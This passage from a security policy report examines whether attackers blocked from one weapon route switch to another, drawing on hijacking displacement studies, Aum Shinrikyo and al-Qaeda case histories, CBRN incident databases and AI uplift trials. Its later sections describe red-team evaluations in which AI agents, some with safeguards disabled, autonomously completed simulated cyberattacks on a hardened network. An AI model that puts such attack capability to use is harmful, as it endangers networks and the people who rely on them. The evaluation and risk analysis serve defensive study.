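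Vogel also doubts claims of rapid change. At a workshop in London in 2012, she heard Gerald Epstein, then a US homeland security official, describe a "biotech revolution" in which powerful methods spread quickly to everyone. The sociologist Paul Martin instead described a slower "evolution", based on case studies that followed technologies for 20 to 30 years. Innovations in biotechnology typically took about 35 years to mature and become useful. Vogel favours Martin's model but notes that the cases were commercial. Companies have to satisfy regulators and make a profit, but attackers don't, so 35 years is probably too long an estimate for them.

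In her article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology would put biological weapons within reach of the untrained, and that AI is only the latest. She thinks these forecasters mistake instructions for skill. They also concentrate on designing an agent and neglect the later work of producing it, keeping it stable and delivering it, each of which takes different expertise. Even with AI help on problems as they arise, a user without training in the field can't tell good advice from bad.

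Her last point will weaken as AI systems make fewer mistakes, because a novice will have fewer errors to catch. Her points about manual skill and local conditions don't depend on the quality of the advice, and laboratory trials with AI can test them directly. The record of failed predictions is mixed. Students now use techniques that were once difficult, and someone who predicted in 1985 that those techniques would become easy would have been right.

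De-skilling makes biological training less necessary for everyone, so chemists, programmers and complete beginners all come closer to a trained microbiologist in what they can do. This differs from carry-over because a chemist's existing training becomes no more useful in biology.

### What other fields know about transfer

Psychologists have studied the transfer of learning for more than a century and have often found less of it than teachers hoped. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The training helped much less with the new tasks than with the original one. They concluded that training in one task improves another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". On that view, a microbiologist's laboratory techniques would be almost no help with network intrusion, but skills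 that both kinds of work use, such as keeping careful records or isolating the cause of a fault, would help somewhat.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in the early 1980s that people may also fail to use knowledge they already have. They gave students a puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one student in ten found it unaided, compared with about three in ten of those who had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army and sending it down several roads. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, about three in four found the answer.

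So some knowledge that could carry over goes unused until somebody points out the resemblance, and a colleague or an AI system could well do that. An attacker may therefore have more useful knowledge than their unaided behaviour suggests. But the hint helped the students use an idea they had read minutes earlier. It would help far less with a skill that takes practice.

Labour economists are more optimistic about how well skills transfer. In *How general is human capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) compared occupations by the tasks they involve and found that skills are more portable than earlier research had assumed. Skill at particular tasks, which workers can use in any occupation that involves them, accounted for up to 52 per cent of overall wage growth. This suggests that workers who leave an occupation don't lose nearly all of their valuable skill, as they would if most of it were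 specific to that occupation.

In the same study, workers moved mainly to occupations with similar tasks, and the more experience they had, the more similar the new occupation tended to be. Applied to weapons, this suggests that a chemist might move into biology but rarely into hacking, and that the most experienced attackers, who are also the most dangerous, would be the least likely to switch. The comparison is loose, because employees choose moves that protect their wages, and an attacker with no route left might accept a move that an employee would reject.

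Research on criminal careers seems to count against the idea that specialised skill limits switching. Studies have repeatedly found that most repeat offenders commit several kinds of crime, such as theft, violence and drug dealing, with at most a mild tendency to specialise. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in 1990 that such people have little self-control and take whatever easy opportunity comes along.

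These offenders' versatility shows that willingness to offend isn't tied to one kind of crime, even where skill is. If attackers resembled them, being blocked from one kind of attack would hardly stop them from committing violence. But the crimes in those studies mostly take little training, so this versatility isn't evidence that an offender could learn a difficult skill such as virology. If Gottfredson and Hirschi are right about its cause, such people would respond to a closed route by picking something easier, such as a gun, rather than spending years on another difficult weapon.

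### Close and distant routes

The biological and chemical routes are the closest pair. Both involve laboratory work, production and physical delivery, so a person trained for one has some of the "identical elements" for the other. But Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, takes from Ouagrham-Gormley's book that scientists can't easily carry their expertise even from virology to biochemistry. An attacker moving between biology and chemistry would probably save some time on the basics but still need years of learning for a large-scale attack.

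Chemical and cyber skills overlap only in knowledge of how industrial plants work. An engineer who has run a chemical plant already has the kind of plant knowledge that an operation like Stuxnet requires, but still can't get into the network. That knowledge is also of no use against a bank or a hospital's records.

Skills carry over least between biology and cyber. Many biologists now write software to analyse data, but analysing a genome and breaking into a defended computer have little in common beyond the programming.

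Planning, learning and management skills carry over much better than any of these technical skills, and the simple form of the argument leaves them out. Vogel describes work by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos National Laboratory on "transactional knowledge", Sims's term for the skill of co-ordinating different technical communities so that each contributes to a common goal. A leader who had learned this while managing chemists could use much of it with programmers.

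General abilities of this kind make the missing expertise quicker to acquire, though they don't replace it. In the earlier invented example, the microbiologist still faced 55 units of effort before a cyberattack. If a scientist's habits of study and experiment cut that by a fifth, to 44, the value of the cyber route would rise from −25 to −14. Switching still wouldn't be worthwhile, but AI would have to supply only a little over 14 units of help to change that, instead of a little over 25.

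Experience with one kind of attack should help organisations more than loners when they switch to another, since a loner has no use for the ability to manage a team. It should help groups in hiding less than open ones, because the secrecy that Ouagrham-Gormley describes would slow their learning on the next route too.

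## What have attackers done when a weapon was closed to them or failed?

The best-measured case of attackers losing a weapon is aircraft hijacking. In January 1973 the United States made airports screen every passenger, mostly with metal detectors, and hijacking suddenly became much harder. Terrorists carried out enough other attacks before and after that date for researchers to look for a shift between types of attack. Biological and chemical plots are too rare for this, so the evidence about them comes from incident databases and a few case histories.

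### What followed the metal detectors

Enders and Sandler looked for such a shift in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using the number of transnational attacks of each kind in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, estimates how the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind, and whether it jumped when a policy began. In simplified form:

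*y*ₜ = *a* + *A* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ lists the number of attacks of each kind in quarter *t*, *a* is a set of constants, and *A* describes how attacks in one quarter affect those in the next. *D*ₜ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, so *b* is the immediate change in each kind of attack, and *e*ₜ is random variation. A negative *b* for hijackings and a positive one for kidnappings would look like substitution. Because *A* links the kinds of attack, a change in one can affect the others in later quarters, and the long-run effect of a policy may differ from its immediate effect.

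After the metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. The US National Science Foundation reports that Sandler concluded the shift from attacking buildings to attacking people may have meant fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

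For their 2006 review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven with even moderately rigorous evaluations of a counterterrorism measure. Five of the seven dealt with airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, reports that the review's pooled results showed about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period (usually three months) and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The change in total attacks was not statistically significant. The site rates airport screening "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings.

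On these figures, roughly one other attack replaced each hijacking that screening prevented. That ratio is unreliable, though, because the five studies are far from independent. Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley worked on four of them, and the periods overlap heavily, so pooling the results is closer to analysing one body of data several times. Nearly all the data are from before 1989, and the 1968–1988 series includes only 20 quarters from before metal detectors were introduced.

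In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, also agreed to prosecute or return them. Kidnapping may have been spreading at the time for reasons unrelated to airports. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 in early 1973 combines the effects of the metal detectors, the agreement and any such trend.

Not all the hijackers were terrorists. If Dugan and colleagues are right that the security measures worked mainly on those who were not, many of the people who stopped hijacking planes probably did not become political kidnappers instead.

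The results for embassies are weaker still. Lum and her co-authors extracted 28 findings about embassies and diplomats from the studies. Three showed a fall in attacks, six showed a rise and 19 showed no clear change. Of the findings about airport security, 12 showed a fall, all in hijackings; 13 showed a rise, all in other kinds of attack; and three showed no clear change.

Worldwide totals cannot show whether the same attackers changed methods. If one group gives up hijacking while an unrelated group takes up kidnapping, the totals look just like displacement. Hsu and Apel avoided this problem by following only groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors arrived. They used the Global Terrorism Database to test whether these groups' methods, targets and weapons changed afterward. They found a complicated mixture of displacement and its opposite, a diffusion of benefits.

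Hsu found less displacement in other studies. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) tested three security measures in the same way and found that in most cases terrorists did not move to other weapons, targets or types of attack. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for the idea that the security measures that followed September 11 had pushed attacks from the United States onto American targets abroad.

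That last result needs careful interpretation because governments were also hunting the attackers. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks costlier or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill the attackers. Killing or imprisoning terrorists also prevents attacks on embassies abroad, but it doesn't show whether they could have switched. Metal detectors provide better evidence because they left the attackers free to try something else. Some probably did, but the replacement was probably less complete than the pooled figures imply.

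### Did the replacements need new skills?

A group that can hijack an aircraft already has people who can handle weapons, control hostages, and bargain with a government. Kidnappings and barricade missions use almost all of these skills, and an assassination can require fewer. The University of Alabama summary of Enders's research describes the attacks that replaced hijackings as other logistically complex events, such as kidnapping. In the switching condition, the carry-over *C* covered most of the expertise *E* that the new attack required, so switching was easy.

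These moves are therefore what we would expect if expertise limits switching. They would count against the limit only if the hijackers had taken up an unfamiliar weapon, such as a pathogen. But the metal detectors did not really test the limit. A group that could turn to kidnapping within a month had no reason to spend years learning microbiology. Someone blocked from a biological attack is in a different position, because no comparably harmful attack uses mostly the same skills.

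The hijacking studies are more useful as evidence about motivation. Terrorists who changed methods evidently still wanted to attack after losing one way to do it. If blocked attackers rarely move to a very different route, a general loss of interest in violence is not the obvious explanation.

Lum and colleagues report that retaliatory strikes such as the American air raid on Libya in 1986 increased terrorism in the short run. The increase after that raid was mostly in threats and minor bombings, which take few resources, and less in hijackings and hostage-taking. This suggests that groups in a hurry to respond use methods they can organise quickly.

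### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group to have failed with one mass-harm weapon and then killed with another. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton reconstructed its programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly through interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, summarises its findings on the biological work in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

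Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran candidates in the 1990 parliamentary election, spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. He then ordered his followers to acquire a bacterial toxin. They released what they had made at several places that spring, apparently without making anyone ill.

In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum Shinrikyō leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The group expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It returned to biological weapons in 1992 with anthrax, which it released in Tokyo in 1993, again with no known human casualties. It then went back to the toxin, which failed again. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* also dates the secret production of sarin, a nerve agent, to 1993.

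Aum used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 deaths for the two attacks. Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries for Tokyo alone, which leaves seven deaths for Matsumoto. One victim of each attack died many years afterwards, so later counts are eight for Matsumoto and 14 for Tokyo. The number of injured is less certain because it includes many people who went to hospital with mild symptoms or none.

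The group's chemical and biological programmes overlapped, so it did not simply switch from biology to chemistry. Chemical facilities were already under construction when the police made their arrests in 1990. Bleek describes the chemical programme as running in parallel with the biological one and only eventually replacing it. Asahara concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

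There is little sign that anyone in Aum turned biological skill into chemical skill. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology. According to Danzig, quoted by Global Security Newswire, growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which Endo lacked as a virologist, so his training was a poor fit even within biology. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Danzig argued that people with appropriate training found the chemical work familiar, and the equipment was easy to buy.

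Endo worked on chemistry as well as biology. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says that he and Tsuchiya made the sarin in 1993, so some of his laboratory experience may have been useful there. That doesn't show he could have done the work without a chemist, and Aum succeeded with chemistry mainly because it had recruited one.

The organisation did carry over between the biological and chemical programmes. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally committed the group's crimes, from murdering individuals to releasing biological and chemical agents, and Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier for them. Both programmes relied on the same money, land and secrecy, so one arrest over a land deal stopped work on both for a time, although the police knew about neither.

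Aum shows that a group blocked from one route can have another, but it had thousands of members, plenty of money, and specialists in both biology and chemistry. A lone virologist in Endo's position would have had no chemist like Tsuchiya to turn to.

Aum's biological attacks harmed nobody, so the group lost nothing in practice by abandoning them. If the government had blocked the biological work in 1990, Aum might have concentrated on chemistry sooner. Closing the route that looked more dangerous could then have brought the sarin attacks forward.

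### Al-Qaeda's two programmes

American warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons, according to a 1999 memo that a journalist later recovered from a computer in Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's future leader, remarked that the group's enemies had repeatedly said how easy these weapons were to make. He looked for specialists and found first a Pakistani microbiologist and later Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in California. The 9/11 Commission reported that Sufaat spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar.

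The chemical work was largely separate, and its central figure was Abu Khabab al-Masri, who taught the use of explosives and poisons at a camp near Jalalabad and tested crude poisons on animals. The leaders gave the two routes to different people, as Aum's leaders had, but unlike Aum they got no mass-casualty weapon from either. Someone who already works with chemicals needs little new expertise to work with both explosives and simple poisons, as Abu Khabab did, and doing so did not bring him closer to what Sufaat was attempting.

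The American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended both efforts in late 2001. Al-Qaeda and its followers kept using bombs, as they had all along. On September 11, al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft, more than any terrorist group has killed with a biological or chemical weapon. Because al-Qaeda's fallback was far deadlier than these weapons, losing them hardly reduced the harm it could do.

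From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to some of its bombs. The explosions killed people, but the chlorine seems to have killed hardly anyone. American forces then killed or captured many of the bomb makers. The group had extended its skill with bombs into chemistry, but only as far as using a common industrial chemical. Its successor, the Islamic State, went further and made low-quality mustard agent between 2015 and 2017, when it controlled cities and could tax millions of people.

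### How many have tried more than one weapon?

Research on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has long relied on theory or on a few famous cases such as Aum. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced a database meant to change that, called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). It held 517 events from 1990 to 2017, including plots that never became attacks.

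*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a successor dataset at the University of Maryland, which has 593 events from 1990 to 2024. About 77 per cent involved a chemical agent and 22 per cent a biological one. The plotters explored both in 51 events, which is 9 per cent of all events but nearly 40 per cent of the biological ones. Plotters who explored biological agents therefore often explored chemical ones too, while most who explored chemical agents did not explore biological ones.

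These figures overstate how many people could work on both routes. Exploring two agents may mean only reading about them. About half the biological events also involved toxins, which are poisons that come from living things. Some plotters extracted a toxin from plants and never grew an organism, which is closer to simple chemistry than to microbiology. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempted attack in the database has used a toxin.

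The numbers also count events, and one group can account for dozens of them. Binder describes a second database of 541 individuals, going back to 1932, of whom 416 pursued or used chemical agents and 245 biological ones. Those figures total 661, so at least 120 people, or 22 per cent, must appear under both. But the database also links people to the agents their group used, so a member of Aum could count under both without having worked on either.

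Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of groups that pursued more than one type of CBRN weapon. START's *CBRN Activity and Attacks* examines which insurgent groups pursued or used such weapons between 1998 and 2012, but it studies what draws groups to unconventional weapons in general and does not show which groups moved from one type to another. The numbers would be small in any case, since the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) attributes the recorded incidents of chemical terrorism and attempted terrorism to 100 different perpetrators.

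Binder's figures on abandoned plots are more direct evidence about switching weapons. The database has 32 plots that the attackers themselves gave up, and the attackers in 12 of them (37.5 per cent) are known to have gone on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016 a couple in Britain, one of them a pharmacist, planned to use a plant toxin and then turned to a homemade bomb. The true share could well be higher, because someone who briefly considers a chemical attack, drops the idea and then shoots people may leave no trace of the first plan.

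In 2017, a cell in Sydney working for the Islamic State gave up on a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, it returned to the chemical plan, and the police intervened. A controller in Syria gave the cell orders and advice through each change of weapon, so the cell could change plans as fast as the controller could.

These cases suggest that blocked attackers will often fall back on guns or explosives. Binder suggests that a government might prefer not to steer plotters away from an unconventional weapon if a conventional plot would be harder to detect and more likely to succeed. That concern applies to most of the people in these databases, who had little relevant skill, but not to the rare plotter who could realistically cause an epidemic.

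How much expertise limits switching also depends on where the bar for comparable harm is set. In the individual database, 12 people acting alone each killed five or more victims. They killed 203 in all, an average of about 17 each, which is more than died in the Tokyo subway attack. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. So people can kill a dozen or more with chemical or biological agents with very little expertise, and many attackers could switch weapons at that level of harm. Expertise becomes a serious obstacle only to considerably worse attacks, and the historical record contains almost none of those.

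### The case that has never happened

A fair test would need an attacker who could cause mass casualties by one route, a barrier that closed that route but left the attacker free, and enough time afterwards to see what they did. No known case meets all three conditions. Aum gave up on biological weapons that had never worked. Al-Qaeda lost its laboratories, its camps and many of its people at once, so several things could explain why it didn't start again.

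The most skilled biological attacker on record is probably Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI held solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He is not known to have attacked again by any route, but he kept his job and laboratory access for years afterwards, so his route did not close. He died in 2008 before he could be tried, and an independent scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

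Even a few clean cases of attackers failing to switch would be weak evidence that most attackers cannot. If half of all capable attackers would find another route to comparable harm after losing their first, the chance that three in a row would fail is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. It would take five failures in a row to bring the chance below the conventional 5 per cent threshold, and that assumes the cases are independent and typical.

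Secrecy biases the small set of known cases. Binder's databases use only public sources and have no information on education for 393 of the 541 individuals. The people whose training is known are those whom journalists or courts described in detail, and they are probably the more remarkable ones. More than a third of the individuals operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Groups that switched successfully in countries with closed courts, or that gave up quietly, are likely to be missing.

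The gap is widest for cyberattacks. All these databases start from attackers' interest in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a biologist who abandoned a pathogen and learned to break into networks would appear only if investigators had discovered the original plot. Aum came closest to having people in all three fields. In 2000 Japanese police revealed that companies linked to the sect had written software for dozens of businesses and several government agencies. No mass-harm cyberattack followed, but by then Asahara was in prison and the sect had renounced violence. Its programmers had access, but nobody knows whether they had the skill or the wish to use it for an attack.

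## On which routes does AI supply the missing skill?

Nearly all the attackers in that record worked without AI, so their failures cannot show how much of the missing skill AI now supplies. Controlled trials of uplift provide more direct evidence, as do capability tests, in which the AI system does the task by itself. Researchers have run most of the trials in biology and the most demanding capability tests in cyber, but have published very little on chemistry.

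### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier, the largest of its kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in biology. The organisers told them what to achieve and left them to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The core workflow was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The AI group could use any of the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

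Four AI users (5.2 per cent of their group) and five internet users (6.6 per cent of theirs) completed this workflow. With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it does not rule out that AI doubled the small number who completed the workflow.

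The intermediate results lean towards AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and it succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They used this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. But an attacker isn't limited to eight weeks, and someone who gets further in that time may be more likely to finish eventually.

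The result surprised people who had seen AI systems outscore virologists in written tests. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that most of the experts and forecasters were surprised and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

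According to the same post, the trial supports only limited conclusions. It tested one threat, a novice using AI to do unfamiliar laboratory work, and its results depended on how well participants used the models as well as on what the models could do. About 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to show a model. People may get better at using the models, and other companies may build tools that make the same models more useful. However, conditions in the trial were also easier for novices, who had a stocked laboratory and nothing to hide.

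Other bench trials are too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists two from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the other, with ten, had results that leaned in favour of AI.

### Biology at the computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and others were design and coding tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from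 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had no AI. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices must sometimes have overruled a correct answer or asked for the wrong thing. On this kind of task, a person who knows no biology may get the best result by giving the model the whole problem.

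A likely explanation for the gap between the two studies is what participants had to do with the AI's answer. In the computer study, a correct answer completed the task, while participants in the bench trial still had to do the work by hand, over days, with living material that might die for reasons nobody had described to the model. Participants in both groups of the bench trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Newer AI does not explain the gap, because both studies used leading models from around mid-2025, and some were probably the same.

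The measures also differ. A ratio depends on how well people do without help. In the internet group, 55.3 per cent managed to grow cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if every AI user had succeeded. This ceiling doesn't explain the result for the core workflow, where the low baseline left plenty of room to improve.

The bench trial doesn't fit a simple division between digital and hands-on work very well, though. AI helped most with growing cells, a manual, repetitive task for which participants could get clear step-by-step instructions. It was a poor guide to assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing the right fragments at a computer, and the models often got these wrong. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often.

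Failures like that one matter a great deal in a chain of tasks, because gains at each step compound. If AI had raised the chance of success at each of the three core tasks from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all three would have risen from 12.5 to 21.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. In the trial the gains did not compound, and the AI group fell behind at only one step, the last stage of assembling DNA. Better models may well remove that obstacle, since it came from wrong answers rather than a lack of manual skill. Whatever part of the remaining difficulty is manual will probably change more slowly.

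*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the review cited earlier, concludes that current uplift is mainly digital. It also cites an analysis arguing that researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier. A laboratory trial of the best 2026 models would test that claim, but nobody appears to have published a sizeable one.

### Cyber: advice and execution

In a trial of simulated cyberattacks, people with chatbots did not do much better than people without them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted the attacks, half of them with AI. Most differences between the groups in completing a whole attack were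 not statistically significant, and hardly anyone in either group finished the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. The novices gained most at the start, where AI seems to have given them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. The models refused some requests from half of the AI users, which probably reduced the effect.

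RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Anthropic's Claude Code with models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The human participants had worked for up to eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

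The rerun used newer models and a different way of working, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. RAND researchers operated the agent, so the conclusion that novices could do the same is only an inference, though a reasonable one. No one defended the simulated systems. Still, attacks that almost everyone had failed to complete a few months earlier, including people with some security training, now took less than an hour and required no expertise.

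To benefit from advice, a person has to know what to ask, understand the answer, follow it, notice when it hasn't worked and describe the failure accurately enough to get a better answer. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a newcomer to the field is bad at all of them. An AI agent does nearly all of this itself. The person supplies a goal, pays for the computing and judges whether the result is what they wanted.

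AI advice supplies only as much of the missing expertise as the user can absorb. When AI does the work itself, it can supply almost all the missing expertise for work on a computer, whatever the user knows. Expertise carried over from another route then hardly matters, so a microbiologist who delegates an intrusion is in the same position as a novice who does. OpenAI builds this distinction into its risk levels. A model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

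AISI's hardest test measures execution of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an infrastructure fault. It was only in April 2026 that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

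Twelve successes in a row do not establish that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still complete 12 independent runs about one time in twenty. The difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to an attacker, though, because runs are cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

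The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. However, AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' results.

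Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the test's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

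*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for Sol, and on 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

None of these tests measured mass harm. Taking control of a company's research network is a serious crime, but most people would consider it much less serious than an epidemic. An attack on a physical plant, such as Stuxnet, also requires engineers who know the plant, and a test on an office network does not show whether AI can replace them. AI has removed most of the skill barrier to a cyberattack for a blocked biologist who wants to cause disruption or theft, but the tests so far cover only some of the skills the biologist would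 lack if the goal were deaths on a large scale.

### Chemistry

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, ran the only large public trial with a separate result for chemistry. They recruited people with a little relevant education, such as one college chemistry course but no degree, and asked them to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trial had 527 usable entries, with 120 to 140 participants in each field. One group used only a search engine, a second used an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

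Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons. In chemistry, AI did not improve the science of the plans, but it improved some practical aspects, such as avoiding detection, when people revised an existing plan. The results for biology were the least concerning.

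Experts rated 69 per cent of the chemical plans made with AI as reflecting instruction of expert quality or better, compared with 19 per cent of the biological plans. Yet the chemical plans were no better scientifically than those of people with a search engine. Either the participants could not turn good instruction into a better plan within a few hours, or the internet already contained what they needed. The second explanation would mean that AI adds little to chemical planning because information was never the main obstacle.

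Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about whether they would work. The trial tested only one model, which its makers modified before release after seeing the radiological result. An earlier Anthropic trial, in 2024, covered chemical weapons together with the other kinds and found no significant uplift among 30 experts. However, it used Claude 3, which is now several generations old.

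There appears to be no public chemical equivalent of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which put novices at a laboratory bench and included a control group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two research systems built on GPT-4, ChemCrow and Coscientist, that planned chemical reactions and directed laboratory machines to carry them out. Skilled chemists ran these demonstrations with automated equipment, so they are weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Companies and governments may have better evidence that they have not published, since detailed results on chemical weapons could be dangerous. For now, any claim that AI has made the chemical route much easier, or that it has not, rests on one written exercise.

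### Results that age at different speeds

Bench trials take so long that the models they test are old by the time the results come out. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models during it. Its senior author, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each.

| Study | Setting | When tested | AI tested | Who did the work |
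| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology, bench | June to August 2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Novices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology, computer | Around mid-2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Novices |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Cyber, simulated attacks | September 2025 to January 2026 | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Novices and technical people |
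| Sperisen and colleagues | Cyber, same attacks | 2026 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | AI agent |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four weapon types, written plans | Published 2026 | One unreleased Amazon model | People with a little training |
| AISI | Cyber, hardened network | Published December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AI agent |

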